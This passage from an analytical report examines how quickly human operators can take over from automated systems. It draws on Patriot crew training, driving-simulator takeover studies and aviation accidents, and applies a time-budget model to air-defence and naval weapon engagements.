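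An air-defence operator could develop the same habit when a computer highlights suspicious tracks, even if the operator still makes every decision. Better evidence would come from a randomized trial in which some doctors used AI for several months, others did not, and both groups then worked without it.

### What Patriot crews never learned

Unlike pilots and endoscopists, many Patriot operators never had a high level of skill to lose, according to Hawley. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley calls it a myth that people need less expertise as automation increases. To intervene well, operators have to understand how the system reaches its decisions, and a more automated system is usually more complicated.

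Patriot training concentrated on getting soldiers certified to join the duty rota. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized it for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. Instructors judged crews mainly by whether they followed procedures correctly. Hawley thinks this made the operators as brittle as the software. A soldier drilled to fire promptly at an anti-radiation missile may also fire promptly at a Tornado jet that the system has mislabeled as one.

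The Army made this worse by routinely reassigning soldiers before they became proficient. A unit with this much turnover has few experts to teach its next crew. Within a few years, it could develop the gap in skill between generations of operators that Bainbridge feared in process plants.

Hawley reports no training hours, posting lengths or test scores, so this is an insider's judgement. He wrote in January 2017, and the Army may have changed its training and postings since then.

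If he was right about the crews, the more comforting results from aviation don't apply to them. Casner and colleagues found that people retain steering skills reasonably well, but only if they have learned them thoroughly.

### Tasks that nobody can take back

Crews have no manual skill to preserve in defending against ballistic missiles, because even the most skilled crew in the Army could not do the automation's work if it failed during an attack. Experiments on how well operators perform after returning to manual control therefore have little bearing on this part of the job.

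The crew still has to judge things such as whether the track is really a missile, whether friendly aircraft are nearby and whether the launchers should be ready. People can lose these skills or fail to learn them. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, the crews needed to know about ghost tracks, and preferably to have seen one in training. Hawley warns that neither routine training nor long periods of supervision reliably develop the skills people need in extreme situations.

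Whether a person can do a task by hand also depends on the number of targets. An operator might be able to judge two approaching aircraft without the computer's help, but not forty. A task that an operator could take over might therefore become impossible to do by hand within minutes if more targets appear.

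## How long drivers need to regain awareness

Most measurements of how long people need to regain awareness come from studies of cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. In a typical experiment, someone sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the computer drives. After a few minutes, a sound and a symbol signal the driver to take over, and the researchers record what the driver does next.

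Most studies report takeover time, which runs from the warning (or from the failure, if there is no warning) to the driver's first control action. A driver can brake or steer before understanding the traffic, so takeover time may be much shorter than the time needed to restore situation awareness. Both differ from the time budget, the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the last moment when it can still work.

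### From the warning to the mirrors

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study for German insurers, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath followed drivers through each step of a takeover. They divided 60 people aged 20 to 76 into four groups on a simulated motorway. One group drove by hand throughout, and the other three had a car that drove itself at 120 km/h. Of those three, one group watched the road, one read newspaper articles on a tablet, and one played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. Each drive lasted about five minutes.

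The Tetris players were the most distracted. Nine out of ten of them had completed each step by the following times:

| Step | Seconds after the warning |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| First looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Some of these drivers therefore drove for several seconds before checking their speed or what was behind them.

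Kuehn and colleagues treat glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs of awareness, though rough ones, because a driver can look in a mirror without taking anything in. People who had been driving manually all along did not check immediately either. The distracted drivers checked as much as 5 seconds later than the manual drivers, so automation and distraction together account for at most 5 of the 12 to 15 seconds they took.

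The drivers who only watched the road resemble a weapon's supervisor more closely than the Tetris players do. About 90 per cent of them had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, but they also reacted later than the manual drivers, even though the automation had lasted only five minutes. Early results from a second experiment by the same team suggest that longer drives with nothing else to do make this delay worse, because drivers stop being alert to their surroundings even when they have slept well.

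The delays did little visible harm. When something dangerous happened just after the warning, drivers who had used automation braked as promptly as manual drivers, and collisions and near misses were about as common in both groups. But the simulated car made the takeover easy. It always recognized situations it could not handle, kept driving safely until the driver took over, and stopped by itself if the driver took longer than 10 seconds, as some did.

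Kuehn and colleagues recommend giving drivers more than eight seconds, so that at least 90 per cent can react correctly. The drivers took eight seconds to switch off the automation and several seconds longer to check the mirror and speedometer.

### The first action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all the experiments used simulators. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, was 2.72 seconds.

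This is much shorter than the German figure of 7 to 8 seconds, but the German figure is the time by which nearly everyone had acted, not the average. It also comes from people who were holding a tablet, and Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time.

The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest coming from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time available. Within the same experiment, those with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds more than those with a small one. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how quickly drivers can act from how quickly they see a reason to. A slow takeover may mean that the driver is lost or is sensibly using the available time to look around, while a fast one may be skilful or panicked.

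In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator experiment, 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in situations that were not emergencies. In their tests on real roads, the average was about 3 seconds. The person who took 25.7 seconds might have been much faster in an emergency.

Designing for safety requires knowing how long the slowest people take, which averages don't show. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show what time budget is safe, partly because experimenters usually left out drivers who never responded. Many experiments also tested the same person repeatedly, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, but a weapon operator's first real takeover may be the only one that matters.

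Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time that applies to every situation. They also calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from four car manufacturers' reports, which covered 1,143 takeovers. The drivers were probably test drivers expecting trouble, so this average is a poor guide to how quickly someone takes over after losing track of the road.

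### Rebuilding the traffic

To measure how long drivers take to understand a traffic scene, researchers have to separate this from the time they need to move their hands and feet. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) did this by having 34 participants watch animated clips instead of driving. The clips showed a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars nearby, and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster or at the same speed.

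Different parts of the picture took different times to build up:

- Participants knew which lane the cars were in after about 3 seconds, and longer clips did not help much.
- They stopped getting significantly better at counting the cars after about 7 seconds.
- Their estimates of where the cars were levelled off by about 12 seconds.
- Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip.

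This order makes sense because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. It also fits Endsley's levels fairly well, since position belongs to perception and drivers need speed for projection. Lu and colleagues did not ask drivers what would happen next, so they measured projection only indirectly.

Drivers would probably need longer than this in a real takeover. The participants were young people at an engineering university who were wide awake, had nothing else to do, and knew what the question would be. None of the cars changed lane or speed. However, a driver does not need to know about every car. Someone braking for an obstacle can ignore a car far ahead in another lane, but the test counted that car as much as any other.

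A follow-up experiment, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), bears on this objection. In it, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car just ahead. They first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. They recognized the danger easily but had more trouble choosing the right way to avoid it. In clips of 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80 per cent when there was one.

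Some participants chose correctly but could not reproduce the scene. When a car blocked the left lane and they correctly swerved right, they left that car out of the reconstruction in 31 per cent of cases. They may have forgotten it in the seconds between the two tasks, or acted on it without ever fully registering it. People who judged speeds better tended to make better decisions (the correlation between speed errors and correct decisions was −.43), but this fell short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Knowing the positions of all the cars made almost no difference to decisions.

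People can therefore sometimes act correctly without a complete picture of the situation. But they need the facts that bear on the decision, and they may not know in advance which those are.

### Taking over without looking around

The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in two simulators. While the car drove itself for two to four minutes, they watched films, played Tetris on a phone, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. A warning then told them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. They needed to slow down for roadworks in one scenario and speed up as a traffic jam cleared in the other.

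Takeovers took roughly 3 to 5 seconds on average, depending on the activity, and ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Fast takeovers were not always good. At one of the two sites, only 12 per cent of the people playing on a phone had completely stopped and put it away when they began to drive. The others had skipped that step, which kept their takeover times reasonably short.

Eye trackers recorded where participants looked, from the warning until they had driven for 30 seconds. They looked at the road ahead for more than 20 seconds, but at each mirror for well under half a second on average. Five participants never looked at a mirror in any of their drives. At one site 10.4 per cent of participants, and at the other 16.6 per cent, failed to reach the appropriate speed within 30 seconds.

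The drivers' speeds are better evidence of lost comprehension than their failure to check mirrors. A driver who stays in lane can manage without mirrors for a while, but one who passes a speed-limit sign without slowing down has missed or ignored the reason for the takeover. However, every drive in the experiment included automation, so nobody can tell how many of these people would have neglected their mirrors and missed the sign if they had driven by hand throughout.

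Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between activities. In the 2017 clip experiment, people who felt they had too little time did not necessarily do worse. Both results fit the earlier evidence that people judge their own awareness poorly.

### How much notice is enough

Several teams have tested how well drivers cope with different amounts of notice. In a simulator trial with 27 drivers, cited by Lu and colleagues in their 2017 paper, the automation shut off 2, 5 or 8 seconds before roadworks. All the drivers with 5 or 8 seconds avoided the traffic cones. Three of the nine with 2 seconds hit them, and those nine steered much less steadily overall. Five seconds was therefore enough for drivers who were mostly already watching the road and had one obvious obstacle ahead.

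Drivers need longer to notice hazards that are harder to see. According to Lu and colleagues, Vlakveld and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers were more likely to detect a hazard with 6 seconds' notice than with 4. In 2016, Samuel and colleagues compared 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds' notice in places where a pedestrian might be hidden. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the danger as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Each experiment tested only whether drivers noticed a particular kind of danger, so neither shows that 6 or 8 seconds is enough for full awareness.

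Drivers take even longer to regain fully stable control of the car. Other simulator research suggests that they may need 20 or even 40 seconds after taking over.

Liang and colleagues report that researchers recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds before they must take control. Many experiments use 7 seconds, although the team that popularized this figure noted that drivers' awareness was low after that much notice. The recommendations vary partly because the tests differ. Drivers may need more time to avoid a crash comfortably than just to avoid it, and they take longer to understand a busy road than an empty one. Drivers given too little notice may have to act before they have finished assessing the situation, which Liang and colleagues call "rush control", while those given too much may take the warning for a false alarm.

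United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems give drivers at least 10 seconds to take over before the car stops by itself. Some of the British participants took longer than that. This is tolerable for a car because stopping is usually fairly safe if nobody takes over.

### Watching the hazard and doing nothing

In test-track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues found that paying attention to the road was not enough to ensure that drivers intervened when needed. The researchers who ran the experiments described above all assumed that the main problem was getting the driver's attention back to the road. In Victor's experiments, people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene.

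The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit a bag or a car while looking straight at it. Some who hit a bag may have thought it harmless, but that could not explain why others hit a car.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but wrongly projected what the automation would do. More notice might not have helped them, because they had enough time to look but did not realize they had to act.

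This is probably the driving experiment most relevant to on-the-loop control, because the machine carried on unless the person stopped it. It also suggests that checking whether an operator is awake and facing the screen is not enough. An air-defence operator could watch a friendly aircraft approach the firing line and assume until the last moment that the system would recognize it as friendly.

### From the road to the radar screen

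The participants in these experiments were not supervising weapons, so applying the results to air defence is an inference. But the general pattern should carry over. People can press a button long before they understand a scene, they find objects before they can judge how the objects are moving, and some take several times as long as the average. These results depend on ordinary features of human attention, and there is no obvious reason for operators at a console to differ.

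The number of seconds does not carry over. Drivers have several advantages that a weapon operator may lack.

Drivers are practised at the task they take over. Participants in the German study had held a licence for 18 years on average, and in the 2017 clip experiment, those who drove more often judged distances and speeds better. By contrast, few air-defence operators have ever had to stop their weapon from attacking a friendly aircraft. They may have rehearsed this in training, but Hawley's account of how Patriot crews trained gives little reason to assume so.

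Drivers can also see the road for themselves, so a driver who looks up will see a stationary lorry that the car's computer has overlooked. An operator looking at a radar screen sees the computer's labels, including any that are wrong. Correcting a wrong label takes outside information, and a phone call alone could last longer than the 20-second clips.

The experimental cars usually gave a clear warning, and in the German study it was never wrong. The warning let drivers know both that there was a problem and that they had to act. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers without a warning were only about 0.6 seconds slower on average, but those drivers were responding to an event on the road. When a weapon misidentifies an aircraft, there may be no event to respond to, because the system has not detected its mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado did get an alert, but it was for an incoming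 missile and made them more likely to fire. The time an operator spends noticing that something is wrong must be added to any takeover time taken from driving studies.

Finally, drivers face no enemy. Other road users may be careless, but they rarely try to deceive, whereas an attacker may imitate a friendly aircraft or jam the radar. An unsure driver can also simply brake, as many participants in the 2020 clip experiment did when swerving would have been better. Lu and colleagues considered this a reasonable mistake because braking at least softens a collision. An operator who holds fire against a real missile does nothing to reduce the damage.

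Weapon operators have a few advantages over drivers. An operator already sitting at a console has no tablet to put down and no pedals to find, so may need less than the 6 or 7 seconds that the Tetris players took to get into position. A crew can also divide up the work of checking a track, while a driver is alone. A distant aircraft may leave more time than a lorry 60 metres ahead, but the time available has to be calculated separately for each engagement.

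The physical part of a takeover is therefore probably quicker at a weapon console than in a car, and the mental part slower. How much slower is unknown, but researchers could find out fairly easily by adapting the clip method. They could show trained crews a recorded radar picture for 5 seconds to several minutes, then ask them to place the tracks, say where each is heading and identify any wrong labels.

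## What happens when pilots take over suddenly

Some airline pilots have crashed flyable aircraft after the automation switched off or stopped doing what they expected. They should be better than drivers at taking over from automation, because they train for emergencies, work in crews and have thousands of hours of experience. Accident reports can't show how often these crashes happen, but flight recorders let investigators follow a real takeover second by second in an unexpected emergency. None of the accidents below involved a weapon, so their implications for air defence are inferences.

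### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours later it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot switched off.

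The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report of July 2012:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot took the controls and began to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display became correct again |
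| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does. When the speed readings differed, the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks that protection. The automatic thrust control also switched off.

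A gust tipped the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying overcorrected, moving the sidestick almost from one stop to the other, and also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other co-pilot was reading out error messages and did not notice the climb at first. When he did, he asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

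For most of the first minute, the crew only needed to keep the wings level. The BEA's simulation showed that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its height would hardly have changed. Once the continuous stall warning began, the pilot had to lower the nose and descend, and the longer the pilot waited, the firmer the correction had to be. After about two minutes, the aircraft was falling through 31,500 feet with its wings at about 40 degrees to the airflow. The BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have saved it at that point. The time budget was therefore about two minutes at most, less than half the time the aircraft took to reach the sea.

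### Surprise, practice and confusing warnings

Before the takeover, the co-pilots had discussed the turbulence, adjusted the weather radar and changed course. After it, they quickly noticed that the airspeed readings had gone, but they did not understand that unreliable airspeed was the whole problem or foresee that the climb would use up their speed. In Endsley's terms, they had much of the first level of situation awareness but lost the second and third. The BEA thinks that pilots concentrate less in cruise, which made the disconnection more of a shock, but most of the crew's confusion developed after they took over. The accident is therefore weak evidence that hours of monitoring had reduced their awareness.

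The captain is a clearer example of someone out of the loop. When he came back after about ten minutes away, the aircraft was close to the altitude at which he had left it, but it had since climbed 3,000 feet, stalled and begun to fall. He would have had to ask the co-pilots what had happened, and they could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. An air-defence officer who arrives at a console in the middle of an engagement could have the same difficulty, because the current readings may not show how the situation came about.

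Lack of practice was a separate problem. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. They had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but in a climb shortly after take-off and without the stream of error messages they saw on the night of the accident. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have aimed for a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees because he remembered it from the procedure for a stall warning at take-off. The studies of manual flying looked mainly at skills that pilots had learned and then neglected, whereas these co-pilots had apparently never learned to fly by hand at high altitude.

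The crew also got poor information from the cockpit. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screen didn't show this. It listed the consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the crew may not have noticed the new sound. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. The bars indicated a climb when the stall warning started.

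The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. This is a terrible design for a pilot trying to work out what is wrong, but it probably did not change the outcome, because the aircraft was by then almost beyond recovery.

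Comparing the flight with similar ones helps to separate these causes. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which an A330 or the related A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although there was no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure, and four crews did not recognize the problem. Most of the 13 crews heard a stall warning. The crews kept their aircraft roughly level or descended, and the readings came back.

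These crews coped despite an incomplete understanding and much the same confusing displays, so neither can fully explain the crash. The obvious difference is the steep climb. The crew could have waited out the original fault, but the climb left them with a problem they had to diagnose within about two minutes. The comparison can't show whether surprise or lack of practice was more to blame for the climb. But surprise alone need not be fatal. In 2003, the crew of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM also pulled the nose up sharply after the probes iced over. They pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

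The Air France crew could safely have held the aircraft steady while they worked out the fault, much as a driver can brake. An air-defence crew under attack may have no such safe option.

### A throttle that no longer held the speed

The Air France crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013, did not realize that part of the automation was no longer controlling the plane.

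According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this had put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

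The pilot flying, an experienced airman training as a captain on the 777, had taken over only part of the job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), he told investigators that he was controlling the descent by hand and thought the autothrottle would manage the speed.

At 500 feet, the aircraft happened to be at the correct speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, which would bring it to the ground in 25 seconds. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. The monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, according to slides from the NTSB's board meeting. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft no longer could. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

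The automation was hard to predict. The crew switched the two flight directors off and on during the approach, but never had both off at once. Turning both off together would have made the autothrottle start controlling speed again. The aircraft's manuals did not mention the pilots' informal practice of cycling these switches. The NTSB also faulted Boeing's description of the system and Asiana's training, which had not prepared the pilot well enough for visual approaches.

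Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The airspeed was on the display throughout, and anyone who checked it in time could have added thrust without knowing about HOLD. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. The pilot's mistake resembles that of the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who apparently did not realize that launchers would fire as soon as they left standby. Both gave an input that made sense for the mode they thought the system was in.

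### The Nogales drone

The crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 is the closest parallel in aviation to taking over a remote weapon. The unarmed aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which used it to patrol the border. An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, piloted it from the ground.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the control station's two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, and one lever's function depended on which console was in control. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward let fuel reach the engine, and moving it to the middle cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

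The pilot's console froze during the flight, so he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist included matching the levers before a transfer, but he did not consult it. The lever on the camera console was still in the middle, so the transfer shut off the fuel and the engine stopped.

The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main screen on the second console did not show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't normally need it. Another screen mixed the engine warning with several others in no order of priority, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too.

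The pilot then sent the drone onto the route it was programmed to fly if it lost contact with the ground. Without an engine, it sank too low for the radio link to reach it and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The second console had been working the whole time, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had also accidentally cut the fuel to a very similar drone while switching positions, but they restarted the engine.

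This accident provides little evidence about the effects of long monitoring, because the pilot was already flying the drone when his console froze. It is better evidence that a takeover can cause a fault and simultaneously remove the information a person needs to find it. In an ordinary aircraft, the pilot would probably have heard or felt the engine stop. A remote operator has only the display, and this pilot had just moved to one set up for a different job.

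A weapon crew could have the same trouble when switching from a frozen console to a backup. The backup might have a different firing mode selected or show a different set of tracks, and the crew would have to discover this during an engagement. However, the Nogales pilot had no targets to identify and no enemy to deal with. He was also flying without the instructor that his approval to fly the Predator B required, so a better-qualified operator might have coped.

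The NTSB found that the pilots also did not know what path the drone would first take automatically after losing its link, or what would happen if they had set the wrong altitude for that route. One pilot had entered an altitude at the start of a mission and left it unchanged when the drone moved to an area that needed a higher one. The mistake could have gone unnoticed for as long as the link worked. Operators need to know what the automation will do next both when they take over a task and when they hand it back.

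### How often takeovers fail

These are three accidents out of a great many flights. Gawron's (2019) review of earlier research, *Automation in Aviation*, lists the 26 accidents and incidents that Endsley cited in defending the lumberjack effect. She attributed 58 per cent of them to poor awareness or being out of the loop. She also found that 27 per cent involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 per cent involved difficulty interacting with it, such as getting it to do what the crew wanted. The figures total more than 100 per cent because some cases had several problems.

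In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer, and the aircraft turned away from the airport. Endsley notes in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that they took more than a minute to notice the turn and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards their course while still descending and hit a mountain. The case shows that even a highly experienced crew can take much longer to understand a problem than to notice it.

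The percentages are less informative than they look. Most of Gawron's 26 cases come from a US Federal Aviation Administration report that gave them as examples of problems in the cockpit, so it is unsurprising that such problems are common among them. All but two of the cases happened between 1972 and 1996. The list includes Asiana 214 but not Air France 447.

Even a complete list of accidents would not show how often takeovers fail, because it would leave out the takeovers that went right. Endsley's 58 per cent is the share of recorded cases of trouble in which awareness was a problem, or 15 out of 26. If those 15 cases came from 10,000 sudden takeovers, about one takeover in 670 failed for this reason, but the same 15 cases from 10 million takeovers would make the rate about one in 670,000.

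Insurance Journal (2018) reports that automation-related crashes have become a larger share of airline crashes, but also that crashes overall have become much rarer. The share could have grown simply because engineers and airlines have been better at preventing other kinds of accident, so its growth does not show that pilots have become worse at taking over.

Successful takeovers leave few records. A pilot who disconnects a malfunctioning autopilot and flies on may not think the event worth reporting. The BEA found that crews' incident reports were often too vague for investigators to use, and that the cockpit voice recording was frequently missing by the time anyone looked.

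The 13 airspeed failures that the BEA studied are the most useful data here on takeovers that worked, because they all began with roughly the same fault. Adding Air France 447 would give one crash in 14, which is probably far higher than the true failure rate. The BEA left out several other known cases because it lacked the data to study them, and others may have gone unreported. The figure would also apply only to one kind of fault on two closely related aircraft.

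*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration by Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), examines 14 flights chosen because the crew prevented a worse outcome. Several involved serious engine damage. These cases show that pilots can improvise solutions to problems that no procedure covers, which is a good reason to keep a person able to intervene. But this sample is biased toward success, as the sample of 26 failures was biased toward failure, so neither can show how often crews succeed or fail. Sarter and colleagues conclude that researchers still need data on how crews handle the unexpected in everyday flying.

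## Whether an engagement leaves enough time to intervene

The crew of Air France 447 had about two minutes to save their aircraft. Some weapons finish an engagement in less than six seconds, while others circle for hours before attacking. To judge whether an operator could usefully take over from a particular weapon, its designers have to compare the time the operator needs with the time the engagement allows.

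### The condition for a useful takeover

An operator who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, rebuild a picture of the situation, decide what to do and press the right control. The command then has to reach the weapon. The takeover can work only if:

time to notice + time to rebuild the picture + time to decide + time to act + time to transmit the command ≤ time budget

If these steps take 2, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 seconds, for example, the operator needs 7 seconds. The operator can then intervene in time if the engagement leaves 10 seconds, but not if it leaves 5.

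The time needed to transmit a command is easy to overlook because it is tiny when the operator sits next to the weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the crews of existing supervised weapons are on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. Their commands travel by wire, and someone can disable the weapon by hand if the software doesn't respond. A remote operator may depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the link is lost, the operator cannot stop the weapon, however fast they react, unless it is designed to stop attacking on its own. Scharre calls a weapon that carries on attacking "fail-deadly".

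### How likely an operator is to be in time

The time people need varies between operators and from day to day. Analysts of nuclear plants often use a single figure for it, such as the average or the 95th percentile. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that this can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. They instead estimate the whole spread of times, starting with records of control-room crews handling simulated accidents.

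Nobody appears to have published similar records for weapon crews, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose the needed time has a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which most people are fairly quick and a few are much slower. The median is 7 seconds, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time is 0.5. The chance of finishing within a budget of t seconds is then:

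P(in time) = Φ(ln(t / 7) / 0.5)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. About 25 per cent of operators succeed within 5 seconds, 76 per cent within 10 and 98 per cent within 20. If operators had 8 seconds, about 40 per cent would be too late, though a designer who knew only the median might think that was enough time.

The time budget can vary too, since targets approach at different speeds and from different distances. If its median is 20 seconds and about two-thirds of engagements allow between 15 and 27 seconds, the share of operators who run out of time doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent.

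An operator can also have enough time and still get it wrong. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a method that combines the two risks:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that operators need more time than they have. Pc is the probability that they make a mistake despite having enough time, for instance by misunderstanding what they see. In Victor's test-track experiment, 28 per cent of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. If weapon operators made such mistakes as often, which nobody has tested, about 45 per cent of takeovers with a 10-second budget would fail, rather than 24 per cent, and 28 per cent would fail even with unlimited time.

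The NRC calculates Pt for people working at a normal pace and includes the effects of time pressure in Pc. An operator who rushes may therefore finish in time but be more likely to make the wrong decision.

The lognormal curve probably also underestimates how long the slowest operators take. In this example, only one operator in a thousand needs more than 33 seconds. According to Scharre, operators during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes that another was stuck open. A repair tag covered one indicator light, and another light had failed. A weapon operator with a wrong label on the screen and no outside information could be stuck for just as long.

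### Ballistic missiles, ship guns and loitering munitions

In June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the Patriot crew there knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds, to either succeed or fail". Given 120 seconds, nearly every operator in the illustrative example would intervene in time. But Caine's figure covered the crew's whole task, and an operator watching several missiles at once might need much longer than 7 seconds to find a mistake. If the median were 60 seconds, with the same spread, 92 per cent would be in time.

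An operator who starts to doubt an engagement late has much less than two minutes to intervene. Patriot takes less than 9 seconds to prepare a missile to fire, according to Herrera and Foltynova's *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*. If the operator sees the first sign of trouble when that preparation begins, the chance of preventing the launch is at most 69 per cent. After the launch, the operator would have to abort the missile in flight.

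The guns that warships use as a last defence against missiles leave even less time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes them as built to respond faster than humans can. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* reports that one such gun, Goalkeeper, destroys a missile flying at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it. Even if operators could use all 5.5 seconds, only 31 per cent would intervene in time.

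An operator may have longer to intervene when the target is a friendly aircraft than when it is a missile. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes an early version of the American Phalanx gun that ranked threats at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at 3,600 metres. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers the distance between those points in about 8 seconds, but a jet flying at 250 metres per second takes 22. If the gun mistakes the jet for a missile, the operator still has those 22 seconds. An operator who believes the gun's classification may not realize this, although the jet's slow approach is also a clue that the classification is wrong.

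Ships also carry short-range missiles such as Sea Sparrow. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives Sea Sparrow's flight time as 6 to 25 seconds at the best ranges for an interception, and describes its fire-control system as automatic, with a crew only to intervene. The missile homes in on radar signals that the ship bounces off the target, so turning the ship's radar away from the target should make the missile miss. After launch, an operator would have at most the flight time to do this.

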